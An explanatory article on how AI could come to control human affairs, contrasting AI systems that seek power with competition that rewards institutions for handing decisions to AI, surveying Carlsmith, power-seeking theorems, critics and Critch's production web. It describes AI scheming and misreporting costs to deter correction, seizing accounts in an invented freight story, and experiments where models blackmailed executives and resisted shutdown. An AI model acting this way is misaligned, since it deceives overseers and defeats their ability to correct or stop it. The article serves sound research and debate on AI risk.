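# How AI could come to control human affairs: competition between institutions that rely on it, or AI systems that seek power

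## Two explanations of how AI could come to control human affairs

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed two main ways in which people could lose control of their economies, states and institutions to AI systems. In the first, capable AI systems come to seek power and take it against the wishes of the people who built or run them. In the second, firms and governments that leave more decisions to AI do better than those that leave fewer, until AI systems make most of the decisions that matter. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Better training and closer supervision of AI systems might be enough to prevent the first, but competition could lead to the second even if every system behaved well.

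### Terms

*Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes across many circumstances, whatever they happen to be. Money is the everyday example. A train ticket to Leeds gets its owner to Leeds; someone with a large bank balance can go to Leeds, replace a broken boiler or live through a year without work, and needn't know in advance which of these will come up. *Power-seeking* means choosing actions because they gain or keep power. A person who inherits a fortune from a forgotten aunt has gained power without seeking it. (Whether anything looser than this deserves the name is a matter of dispute.)

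*AI control* is a situation in which AI systems make the decisions that settle outcomes and people cannot in practice reverse them. Some safety researchers use the same phrase for methods of keeping AI systems in check, which is nearly the opposite. Suppose a bank's fraud software freezes a customer's card. If a clerk can unfreeze it after a phone call, people still control the card. But if neither the clerk nor the clerk's boss can unfreeze it, and the bank can't switch the software off because it could not process payments without it, then the software controls whose cards work. The directors would still have the legal right to overrule it, but using that right could ruin the bank.

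*Delegation* is handing a decision to an AI system, with or without human checking. Someone who lets a spam filter delete suspect messages has delegated without checking. If the filter instead moves the messages to a folder that the person skims each week, the person has delegated with checking.

*Selection* is the process by which some variants come to make up more of a population because they grow, survive or attract imitators more than others do. For example, a few bakeries in a town might start opening at six and attract commuters. Ten years later, most of the town's bakeries might open at six without anyone having planned it, because some late openers went bust, one early opener bought two more shops, and the rest changed their hours to match.

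Biologists define selection more strictly. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, starts from three conditions set by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in the relevant ways. Boudry and Friederich treat these as a bare minimum, which a process can meet more or less fully. They consider empires and societies a marginal case, because these grow at different rates but have no clear offspring. The analogy is weaker still when rivals copy each other, as the last bakeries did, because copying mixes the lines of descent. The bakery example therefore uses "selection" loosely, which is enough to say that a population of firms has shifted but not to assume that firms evolve as animals do.

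*Alignment* is the degree to which a system does what the people it serves want. A navigation app that takes drivers by the route they would have picked is well aligned with them. An app that steers them past shops that paid for the traffic is less aligned with drivers, but it may be well aligned with the company that sells it, so it helps to specify whom a system is aligned with. Institutions can also be more or less aligned with the people they serve, as a pension fund can be with its pensioners.

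### The two explanations

*Seizure* is AI control that comes about because one or more AI systems pursue power against the wishes of the people responsible for them. The systems need not be malicious. Money, computing power and protection from being switched off would help a system achieve almost any ambitious goal, so a capable system that plans ahead might pursue them whatever its goal. This claim is called *instrumental convergence*, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has built a premise-by-premise argument for catastrophe on it. Such a system would also have a reason to *scheme*, which means behaving well and hiding its aims for as long as people could still correct it. Boudry and Friederich separate this reasoning from arguments about selection because it would apply even to a system with no evolutionary history.

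*Selection-driven control* is AI control that arises because institutions that delegate more to AI displace those that delegate less, or are copied by them. An insurer that settles claims in a minute takes customers from one that needs a week, so the slower insurer automates too, or shrinks. Each board makes a decision that its shareholders would approve of, and each decision makes it harder for the next board to hold out. Eventually, AI systems deal mostly with other AI systems, too fast for anyone to follow, and the people who might object depend on the results for their living. No institution can go back alone. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, illustrates the idea with a "production web", a network of automated companies that ends up running without people.

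### Two freight companies

An invented example illustrates the difference. Alder and Birch are freight companies that compete for the same customers in the same region. They have equally capable AI systems that can price jobs and plan routes. Alder lets its system send quotes and dispatch lorries without human review. At Birch, a manager has to approve every price and route, so a request that arrives in the evening waits until morning.

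Suppose first that the wait for a manager's approval hardly matters. Customers book a week ahead, each company keeps about half the trade, and Alder's owners stopped checking because they found it tedious. But Alder's system picked up an aim in training that nobody intended, and more authority would serve that aim. When a dispatcher overrules a route, the system's next report gives twice the true cost of the change, and the dispatchers learn to leave the routes alone. The system asks for access to the payments account, gives a good reason, and gets it. It signs five-year contracts with terms too intricate for anyone else to keep track of. When the owners finally decide to bring back a manager's approval, they find the fuel account locked, half the contracts about to default and no working backup of the old software, and they have lost control of the company to the system. If systems like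 this one were used in banks, ministries and power grids, they would seize control on a scale that matters to society.

In a different version of the example, speed is decisive, and neither company's system pursues anything beyond cheap and punctual deliveries. Customers send out requests at all hours and take the first reasonable answer. Alder replies in seconds. Birch, where a manager approves quotes, replies at nine the next morning, after the job has gone to someone else. Alder's system reports truthfully, accepts every correction and would give up its authority if the owners told it to. The owners don't, because business is excellent. Alder buys more lorries. Birch loses a third of its customers and then has to choose between closing and dropping the manager's approval. Some years later, warehouses, shippers and insurers have all arranged their work around instant answers, and hardly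 anyone in the trade remembers how to price a load. An owner could still order a manager to approve quotes again, but would have no customers by the end of the month.

In this version the owners are getting what they want, and a sceptic can fairly say that they remain in charge. A law requiring human approval of every quote would also make Birch's old way of working viable again. As long as a government could pass and enforce such a law, people could still reverse the outcome, and it would be wrong to call it AI control. That description would fit only if the government could not do so, perhaps because it competes with its neighbours for the freight trade and is afraid to slow it down, or because it relies on similar systems itself. How likely that is, and how much control owners keep when their systems serve them faithfully, are among the main points in dispute between people who fear selection-driven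 control and people who don't.

### Two tests

Two thought experiments help to sort cases like these. Both are devices of this reference, with names that the wider literature does not use.

The *replacement test* is to ask whether control would still pass to AI if equally capable systems with no tendency to gain power had replaced the actual ones from the start. The *competition test* is to ask whether control would still pass to AI with the same systems but no competitive pressure, for example if a regulator guaranteed Alder and Birch their present shares of the trade.

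| | Replacement test: does control still pass to AI? | Competition test: does control still pass to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's system schemes | No | Yes |
| No system schemes and Alder grows | Yes | No |

Replacing the AI system with a harmless one would prevent the outcome in the scheming story, because the reports would be accurate and the owners could bring back the manager whenever they liked. Guaranteed market shares would not help Alder's owners, because they stopped checking out of boredom and the system would have had its unintended aim anyway. In the growth story, a harmless replacement would change nothing, because the systems were already harmless. A guaranteed share of the trade would let Birch keep its slow, careful manager for as long as it was willing to pay him.

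Some cases are less clear-cut. Suppose Birch's system secretly wants authority, the need for the manager's approval has always held it back, and then pressure from Alder leads Birch to drop that requirement. The answer to both tests is no, since control passes only if a scheming system and competitive pressure occur together. Or suppose the trade rewards speed and the systems also scheme, so that either cause would be enough without the other. If the real world goes badly, it will quite possibly look like one of these cases.

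The tests also rest on assumptions that can be disputed. The replacement test involves very capable systems with no tendency to gain power. If instrumental convergence is strong enough, such systems might be impossible to build, though the test can still show where the cause lies. The competition test removes competitive pressure but keeps the systems' aims fixed, although competition may have helped produce those aims if developers whose systems took more authority also won more customers.

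Sorting cases matters because the remedies differ. Critch draws a related contrast between describing a disaster through the agents involved and describing it through the process that carried them along. The agent-focused description suggests giving every agent strong preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humanity. The process-focused description suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways of interacting. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, and compares the two descriptions to chemistry and biology as accounts of the human body. His contrast is not quite the one used in the tests, because both of his descriptions fit the same course of events, in which no single agent is chiefly to blame, whereas seizure and selection-driven control are different courses of events.

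### Early versions

The idea that machines could gain control through competition is much older than modern AI. The English writer Samuel Butler got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution. On 13 June 1863, under the name Cellarius, he published a letter in the Christchurch *Press* called "Darwin Among the Machines", reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces*. He wrote that machines had developed from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern* at a pace no animal could match, and that their usefulness to people had driven this development as natural selection drives that of plants and animals. He predicted that machines would in time hold supremacy over the earth, and that man would be to them what the horse and the dog are to man.

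Butler wrote of his machines that "ambition will never torture them," and they depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. They gain control because more people every day spend their lives tending them. The letter thus foreshadows selection-driven control, and it easily passes the replacement test because the machines never had a tendency to seek power. Butler advised destroying every machine at once. If people objected that this was impossible, he added, the objection proved that their servitude had already begun, which is close to the "cannot in practice reverse" in the definition of AI control.

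It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this. In 1865 he published a second piece in the same newspaper, introducing it as the sort of thing that occurs to a man late at night over hot whisky and water. In it he called it a mistake to treat machines as beings that might triumph over mankind, and described them instead as extra limbs. In his view, a rich man who could command a thousand horsepower was a more formidable organism than a poor man, so the power of machines went to whoever owned them. His satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) returned to the idea that machines might triumph and added competition between people. According to a passage in the book, machines cannot struggle with one another, so people struggle for them, and anyone who fails to encourage the good machines and destroy the bad falls behind "in the race of competition".

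In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) applied the idea to firms rather than machines. He expected technology and global competition to keep reducing the number of people in businesses until some existing firms were fully automated. He thought people would keep control, at least on Earth, because robots would have no vote, human voters would write the tax laws, and governments could reach directly into a company's software to make it obey. Human shareholders would still own the companies unless they sold their shares. But he warned that communities that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away, and that superintelligent firms competing for customers would learn to manipulate human minds while "just doing their job". He also allowed for the occasional rogue company with unpleasant goals, which he relied on law-abiding companies to suppress. This possibility hints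 at the second explanation, in which AI systems seek power.

The safeguards apply only on Earth. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, imagined company divisions in space that had outlived their parent firms and were free of taxes and voters. They redesign themselves at will and absorb neighbours that fail to keep up, so Darwinian selection ultimately determines the outcome. Moravec's two settings are a useful comparison for the competition test because similar companies stay tame where voters and tax collectors limit competition, but pursue their own ends where nobody does.

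The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He described populations of minds, either artificial or copied from human brains, in which those that shed traits that slowed their reproduction, such as leisure and perhaps even consciousness, would multiply and displace the others. Evolution could then keep producing complex and intelligent organisation while eliminating everything people care about. He argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits selection favoured. This argument again foreshadows selection-driven control, although Bostrom became better known for the other explanation through his book *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the standard sources for instrumental convergence.

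The closest account to the freight example is *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog, Slate Star Codex. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program that runs the business, and each step increases profit. An automated fund then buys the company, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy would grow strongly but no longer serve any human purpose.

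Alexander himself raised the obvious objection that companies exist to sell to people, or to other companies that do, and that the chain of ownership should eventually lead to human shareholders. He found this mostly convincing, but he worried about accidents, such as a chain of a hundred companies in which each one serves the next slightly wrong, and about the difficulty of regulating firms that exist only as software. He thought that once such firms matched or exceeded human intelligence, the ordinary alignment problem would return, with "maximise shareholder value" as the goal and a regulator's rules as obstacles for a very clever system to get around. The essay therefore begins with selection-driven control and moves towards seizure. Alexander didn't expect this to happen, because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive in a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy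 around it.

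## An AI system that wants power takes it

If Alexander is right about the order of events, the worry is what a few very capable systems would try to do. The most detailed argument that they would seek power is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith stated each step the argument needs and gave it a probability. He put little weight on some ideas that earlier writers relied on, such as a sudden leap in capability or a single system that comes to dominate the world.

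### Carlsmith's argument

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use these predictions in its plans. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness, because it has no model of anything beyond the board.

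Carlsmith calls behaviour *misaligned* when the designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned, since it was still trying to do what its designers wanted. A system engages in *misaligned power-seeking* when it actively tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of a problem with its objectives. If a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms, its behaviour is misaligned and may do great harm, but it isn't trying to gain power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or blocked the engineers who came to disconnect it. The definition excludes power that a system gains without trying.

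Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because he thinks people can stop other failures more easily. A system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it won't resist when people step in. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct a harmful system that did not resist them. Anyone who fears that competition between institutions could put AI in control needs to answer this objection. In the freight example, rivals and customers made it too expensive to correct the software, whether or not it resisted.

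The table gives his premises in shortened form. Each one assumes that those above it are true, and the last column shows the probabilities multiplied together.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
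| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys most of the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. He asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers, and his low and high guesses for every premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Only the first five premises are needed for AI to take control, since the sixth is a judgement about how bad the loss would be.

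Carlsmith has doubts about incentives because companies might automate important work with many specialised programs, none of which plans strategically. For example, a company could replace its chief executive with one program that generates plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, and a third that predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. However, he noted that the programs might plan strategically as a group, even if none of them had the goal of raising earnings.

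The 40% for the third premise reflects reasons on both sides. Developers select systems for measurable behaviour, and they don't directly control or understand the objectives those systems acquire. But developers can train hard against any power-seeking they see, and ordinary testing should expose many bad systems before release. Carlsmith thinks a system could pretend to be better behaved than it is, but only under fairly specific conditions. It would have to care about its own deployment, gain enough from it, and escape detection by people looking for this deception.

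The remaining steps depend on how people respond. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid one. But he also expects less responsible developers to use risky systems anyway, and others to feel pressure to do the same to keep up. A trillion-dollar failure would cost about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, which is still far short of disempowering everyone. He gave less than even odds that a failure of that size would grow into full disempowerment.

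Competition therefore plays a part in the seizure story too. It pushes developers to release systems they have doubts about, and it puts careful developers at a disadvantage if safety measures cost money or reduce performance. Without competition, fewer dangerous systems would be released, but each one would be just as dangerous. So the competition test gives a less definite result for Carlsmith's scenario than for the story in which Alder's owners got bored and stopped checking.

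### Why almost any goal would call for power

The third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things are useful for a wide range of goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012. The usual list includes survival, protecting one's goals from change, better thinking, better technology, and resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated the case for survival with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

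Carlsmith argues that a system that plans strategically in pursuit of a problematic objective will, by default, seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them, and neither team was rewarded for touching the objects. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. This is a toy case, and Carlsmith is unsure how much planning the agents did, but controlling the blocks and ramps became valuable to both teams because it helped them win.

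One objection is that people plan strategically too, and most don't seem to want power very much. Carlsmith answers that this depends on their circumstances. Hardly anyone devotes their life to starting a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too low, but most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A very capable AI system might find many kinds of power as easy to get as the cheque.

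Others object that people want power because evolution gave them the desire, and AI systems will have a different history. This doesn't answer the claim that power is useful for achieving other goals, but Carlsmith takes seriously a stronger version of the objection, that developers may find it fairly easy to train systems not to seek power if they try. Evolution never selected for this. Such a system would understand that power would help it but still wouldn't plan to seek it. He thinks developers may be able to train for this, but he describes it as a delicate dance. He treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim and lists this part of the argument among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

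### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their co-author Andrew Critch later described the "production web". The paper uses the standard model of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to collect reward. In this model, the environment is a list of states, and actions move the system from one state to another. A reward function represents the goal by giving each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

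A simplified example shows how the argument works. A robot stands in a hallway next to its off switch. It can let its owner press the switch, which turns it off for good, or it can go to the kitchen, the garage or the garden and stay there for good. The robot's goal is a ranking of these four outcomes from best to worst, without ties, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible goals. The robot lets its owner press the switch only if "off" ranks first, which is true of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 rankings. Under the other 18, or three-quarters, the robot stays on, although none of the rankings gives any weight to survival for its own sake.

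Most goals favour staying on because every ranking with "off" at the top has a counterpart with the kitchen at the top, made by swapping the two. At least half of all goals therefore favour staying on. Swapping "off" with the garage or the garden gives two more counterparts, which brings the share to three-quarters. If the robot had 999,999 places to go instead of three, only one ranking in a million would put "off" first.

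Turner and colleagues proved a general version of the swap. Suppose the possible end states on one side contain a copy of those on the other, as the three places contain a copy of the single "off" state. If you assign the numbers from any reward function to the states in every possible order, at least as many of the resulting reward functions will favour the larger side as the smaller. The result holds for systems that maximise their average reward over an unlimited run, in environments with finitely many states. A system that has shut down can reach no other state, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

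In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthened "at least half" to "at least three-quarters" for a toy environment that matches the robot's situation, with one terminal state and three other states where the system can stay. They added that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

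The 2019 paper also has an exact definition of power. The power of a state is the average, over a range of reward functions, of the reward that an optimal system could collect from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the most reward a system can expect to collect starting there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the position the system already occupies, and the fraction converts a long-run total into a per-step figure. Suppose the reward for each of the robot's end states is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If the robot is off, it gets the number for "off", which averages ½, so the power of that state is ½. If it can still choose among three places, it takes the best of three numbers,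 which averages ¾, so staying on counts as power-seeking under this definition.

Turner and colleagues noted limits to their result. Real systems rarely find optimal policies, and they usually observe only part of their environment. The main theorem also predicts where an optimal system ends up, not how it gets there, and the paper includes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. The researchers expected their key conclusions to generalise, but only conjectured that optimal systems would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

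### Objections to the theorems and a reply

Nobody builds a robot by picking one of the 24 rankings at random. A sensible owner would try to install one of the six that favour the switch, and if the owner succeeded, the other 18 would not matter. Turner and colleagues conceded that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but answered that it may be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem therefore gives reason to worry about what happens when designers fail to specify the reward they intended, but only if their errors are something like random, and it can't show how often they fail.

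The philosopher David Thorstad has written the most sustained criticism. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he makes the more basic objection that Bostrom's claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals does not show that the agent will pursue power. Agents have many goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the rest for one of them. A novelist could finish more books if she robbed a bank and never had to work again, but novelists rarely rob banks. Thorstad thinks defenders have to show that artificial agents would care so little about the consequences that they would completely disempower humanity to gain power.

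Part of this objection goes away if "goal" means everything an agent cares about, weighed together. The novelist's dislike of prison and of frightening bank clerks then counts among her goals, and robbery no longer serves them. But if a system cares even moderately about people, seizing power from them does serious harm by its own standards, so the argument still has to explain why a system would not care.

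In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers an agent whose desires are random and finds three biases in its choices. It would lean towards options that leave less to chance, that preserve its present desires, and that give it more choices later. He does not find a bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's fears only weakly. Even the preservation of desires is in dispute, since Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

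Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to preserve what is right in the idea. He dropped the assumption that the agent collects reward step by step and let it have any preferences over final outcomes. He calls an agent's preferences "random" if no outcome has an advantage beforehand, no set of preferences is impossible, and the agent cares about something. Gallow had warned that the thesis becomes trivial if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, so Tarsney defined power without reference to what the agent wants. A position gives an agent more power if the agent can bring about a wider range of outcomes from it, each with some probability.

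On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it allows everything the other allows and something more. A random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, but it may not, because the extra possibilities may be useless to it. If the position is better in every direction, as having more money or computing power roughly is, any agent that cares about anything will choose it and will even accept a small risk of disaster for it. Tarsney admits that real positions rarely meet these conditions, because almost every real choice closes off something. He also proved a weaker result for a looser definition, which can compare positions that lead to different outcomes.

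But no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose the robot with four end states must choose between two machines. The first lets it rule out one end state, then picks at random among the other three. The second lets it raise the chance of one end state to ½, and each of the others gets ⅙. A robot that likes three of the states equally and hates the fourth prefers the first machine, which always gives it a state it likes, while the second does so five times in six. A robot that wants only one of the four prefers the second machine, which gives it that state half the time rather than a third of the time. Which machine gives more useful power therefore depends on the robot's goal, which the argument was meant to leave out.

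Tarsney thinks the gap matters much less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would be tempted to seek such power unless they already expected to do very well or the attempt had serious downsides. He thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively little help in predicting what AI systems will do in a world of many powerful agents, where none can expect near-absolute power and seeking it is dangerous. This matters for choosing between the two explanations, because selection-driven control assumes such a world, with rival firms and states that each have their own AI systems.

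He also points out that one agent's power need not take away another's. If a group of friends is ordering pizza and everyone will go along with the first suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, so a system might be averse to power, or have goals close enough to human ones that its power would do no harm. Still, he notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

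### Experiments on current models

The theorems describe ideal agents, but researchers have also tested whether existing models act against their operators. The best-known study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues working with Anthropic, placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. Each model had a harmless business goal and could read and send email without approval. In one scenario, the model learned from company email that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, the blackmail almost disappeared. Explicit instructions against such behavior reduced the blackmail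 but did not eliminate it.

One objection is that the researchers contrived the scenario. They put the affair and the shutdown in the same small set of emails and closed off gentler options, and they reported no case of such behaviour in real use. Some models may also have treated the scenario as a story with an expected ending. To check this, the researchers sorted runs by whether Claude Opus 4 stated in its reasoning that the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The difference counts against the idea that models misbehave only when they think they are in a test. It also makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

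Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler experiment, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews in detail. Models worked through a series of questions, running a script to fetch each one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the script would shut them down. If a model still managed to answer later questions, the researchers counted it as resisting. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Most of the results for the twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

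Two follow-up results make it harder to say what the models were doing. Moving the shutdown command from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, should have made models more obedient. Schlatter and colleagues found that it made them more likely to resist, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people interrupt AI agents. But when Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to call the script, the models stopped resisting. They also stopped when the prompt explained that a more capable system would replace them. That would be odd if the models wanted to survive, and is closer to what one would expect if they had been unsure which instruction mattered more. It also seems at odds with the blackmail experiment, in which the threat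 of replacement was one of the triggers.

*The Law of Stop* refers to a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the least frequent kinds of misbehaviour, at roughly 16%. That is far below the blackmail rates in engineered dilemmas, but it would still be alarming in a system that ran a payments network. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language. It accepts that anecdotes can point to worst cases, but argues that establishing a behaviour requires evidence of how reliably it recurs and how likely it is. It also objects to titles such as "Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming", which imply that current models already scheme.

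Adding shutdowns to ordinary work makes the tests less contrived. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns existing coding benchmarks and logs of real developers' sessions into shutdown tests. It tests seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, in six scenarios that resemble interruptions in real use. This is a better test than a puzzle about a script because it uses the jobs that people give these systems every day. In at least one real attack, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

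The experiments test only part of the seizure view. In the blackmail study, the researchers wrote the model's goal into its instructions, and in the shutdown study, the goal was to finish a list of questions. The results are therefore evidence about whether a model with a goal will sometimes use harmful means when people get in the way. They don't show that training gives models ambitious goals of their own, or that a model would hide such goals for months while it waited for an opportunity.

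### The unwanted goal and the resistance

To seize power, an AI system needs an aim its developers did not want, and it must get past people who try to stop it. Control that arises through competition requires neither. Alder's truthful system had no aim beyond punctual deliveries, and nobody fought it because the owners were making money.

Carlsmith traces the unwanted aim to how developers make AI systems. They reward behaviour they can measure, which is only a stand-in for what they want, and keep whichever system scores best. Several objectives could produce the same good score, and developers can't yet look inside a system to see which one it has. Competition between developers could also produce an unwanted aim. A system with such an aim would seize power only if the aim were ambitious enough to make power worth having and lasted long enough for the system to plan around it. The grid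 system that left one town short of electricity in a storm, for example, had an unwanted aim that gave it no reason to seize power.

Human resistance is the harder problem for a system that seeks power. Carlsmith lists ways a system might gain power, including paying or persuading people to work for it, manipulating politics, developing new technology, coordinating with copies of itself, and threatening destruction. Each takes time or leaves traces, and he does not think a system would be certain to succeed. People might contain a series of increasingly serious failures, recall products, pass laws and even agree on worldwide bans. He points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, and that people have refrained from cloning humans, largely for ethical reasons.

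He doubts that this will be enough, mainly for two reasons. If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, capabilities could grow faster than laws and safety practices can adapt. A system with long-term aims could also behave well for years after its release, until a crisis weakened resistance to it. Carlsmith notes that a power-seeking system might also gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. It would then meet little resistance, since its customers would be giving it authority for the same reason that Alder's owners did.

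## Competition rewards institutions that hand decisions to AI

The best-known story of AI gaining control through competitive selection is Andrew Critch's "production web". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where they ask why economies, states and cultures have served people so far and why they might stop.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, March 2021) tells the story in several versions. In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and rival software companies turn it into "management assistants" that read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly and even settle quarrels. Companies in nearly every industry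 adopt it, some replace their chief executives with it, and those that hold back begin to fall behind.

The most automated companies close more deals, and close them faster. Companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, along with new manufacturers that can build almost anything, trade with each other until they need nothing from companies outside the group. One of them builds an engineering assistant that can also improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the workers at most of these companies. The workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap.

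By then, the companies find banks too slow and pay each other in digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records of the payments. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts are little help because antitrust law is based on consumer welfare, and consumers are better off. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

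Version 1b starts with coding assistants, so engineers automate their own jobs before managers automate theirs. In version 1c, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either do the same or become less important. When citizens ask their governments to shut the companies down, the governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

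Critch varies the details to show which ones don't change the outcome. Managers may lose their jobs before or after engineers, and the companies may abandon the banks or the banks may automate. In every version, AI takes over the work because it is faster than people.

### Processes that do not depend on who acts

Critch calls this kind of development a *robust agent-agnostic process*, and his example is a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is *robust* because if something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It is *agent-agnostic* because the people in front, who choose the route, can change places with the people following them and the group will still reach the restaurant. It might be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one of them away from the restaurant.

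He draws a similar lesson for AI. Aligning or shutting down one system or company may not be enough, and could even be harder than changing the conditions they all operate under. If Birch's owners had refused to let software set prices, Alder or a new company would have carried the freight instead.

Critch thinks a robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that keeps correcting deviations, as a thermostat does when a room cools. He sees competition as the control loop in the production web. A company that brings back human managers loses orders until it removes those managers or its rivals take over its work. Nobody has to intend or monitor this, and Critch advises against treating the process itself as an agent.

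Unlike a thermostat, which has a target temperature, competition pushes firms towards whatever wins orders. If customers insisted on dealing with people, competition would favour firms that kept human staff. Critch also cites policy research on industries in which rivals raced to improve standards, and he endorses a proposal to use competition to produce better AI regulation.

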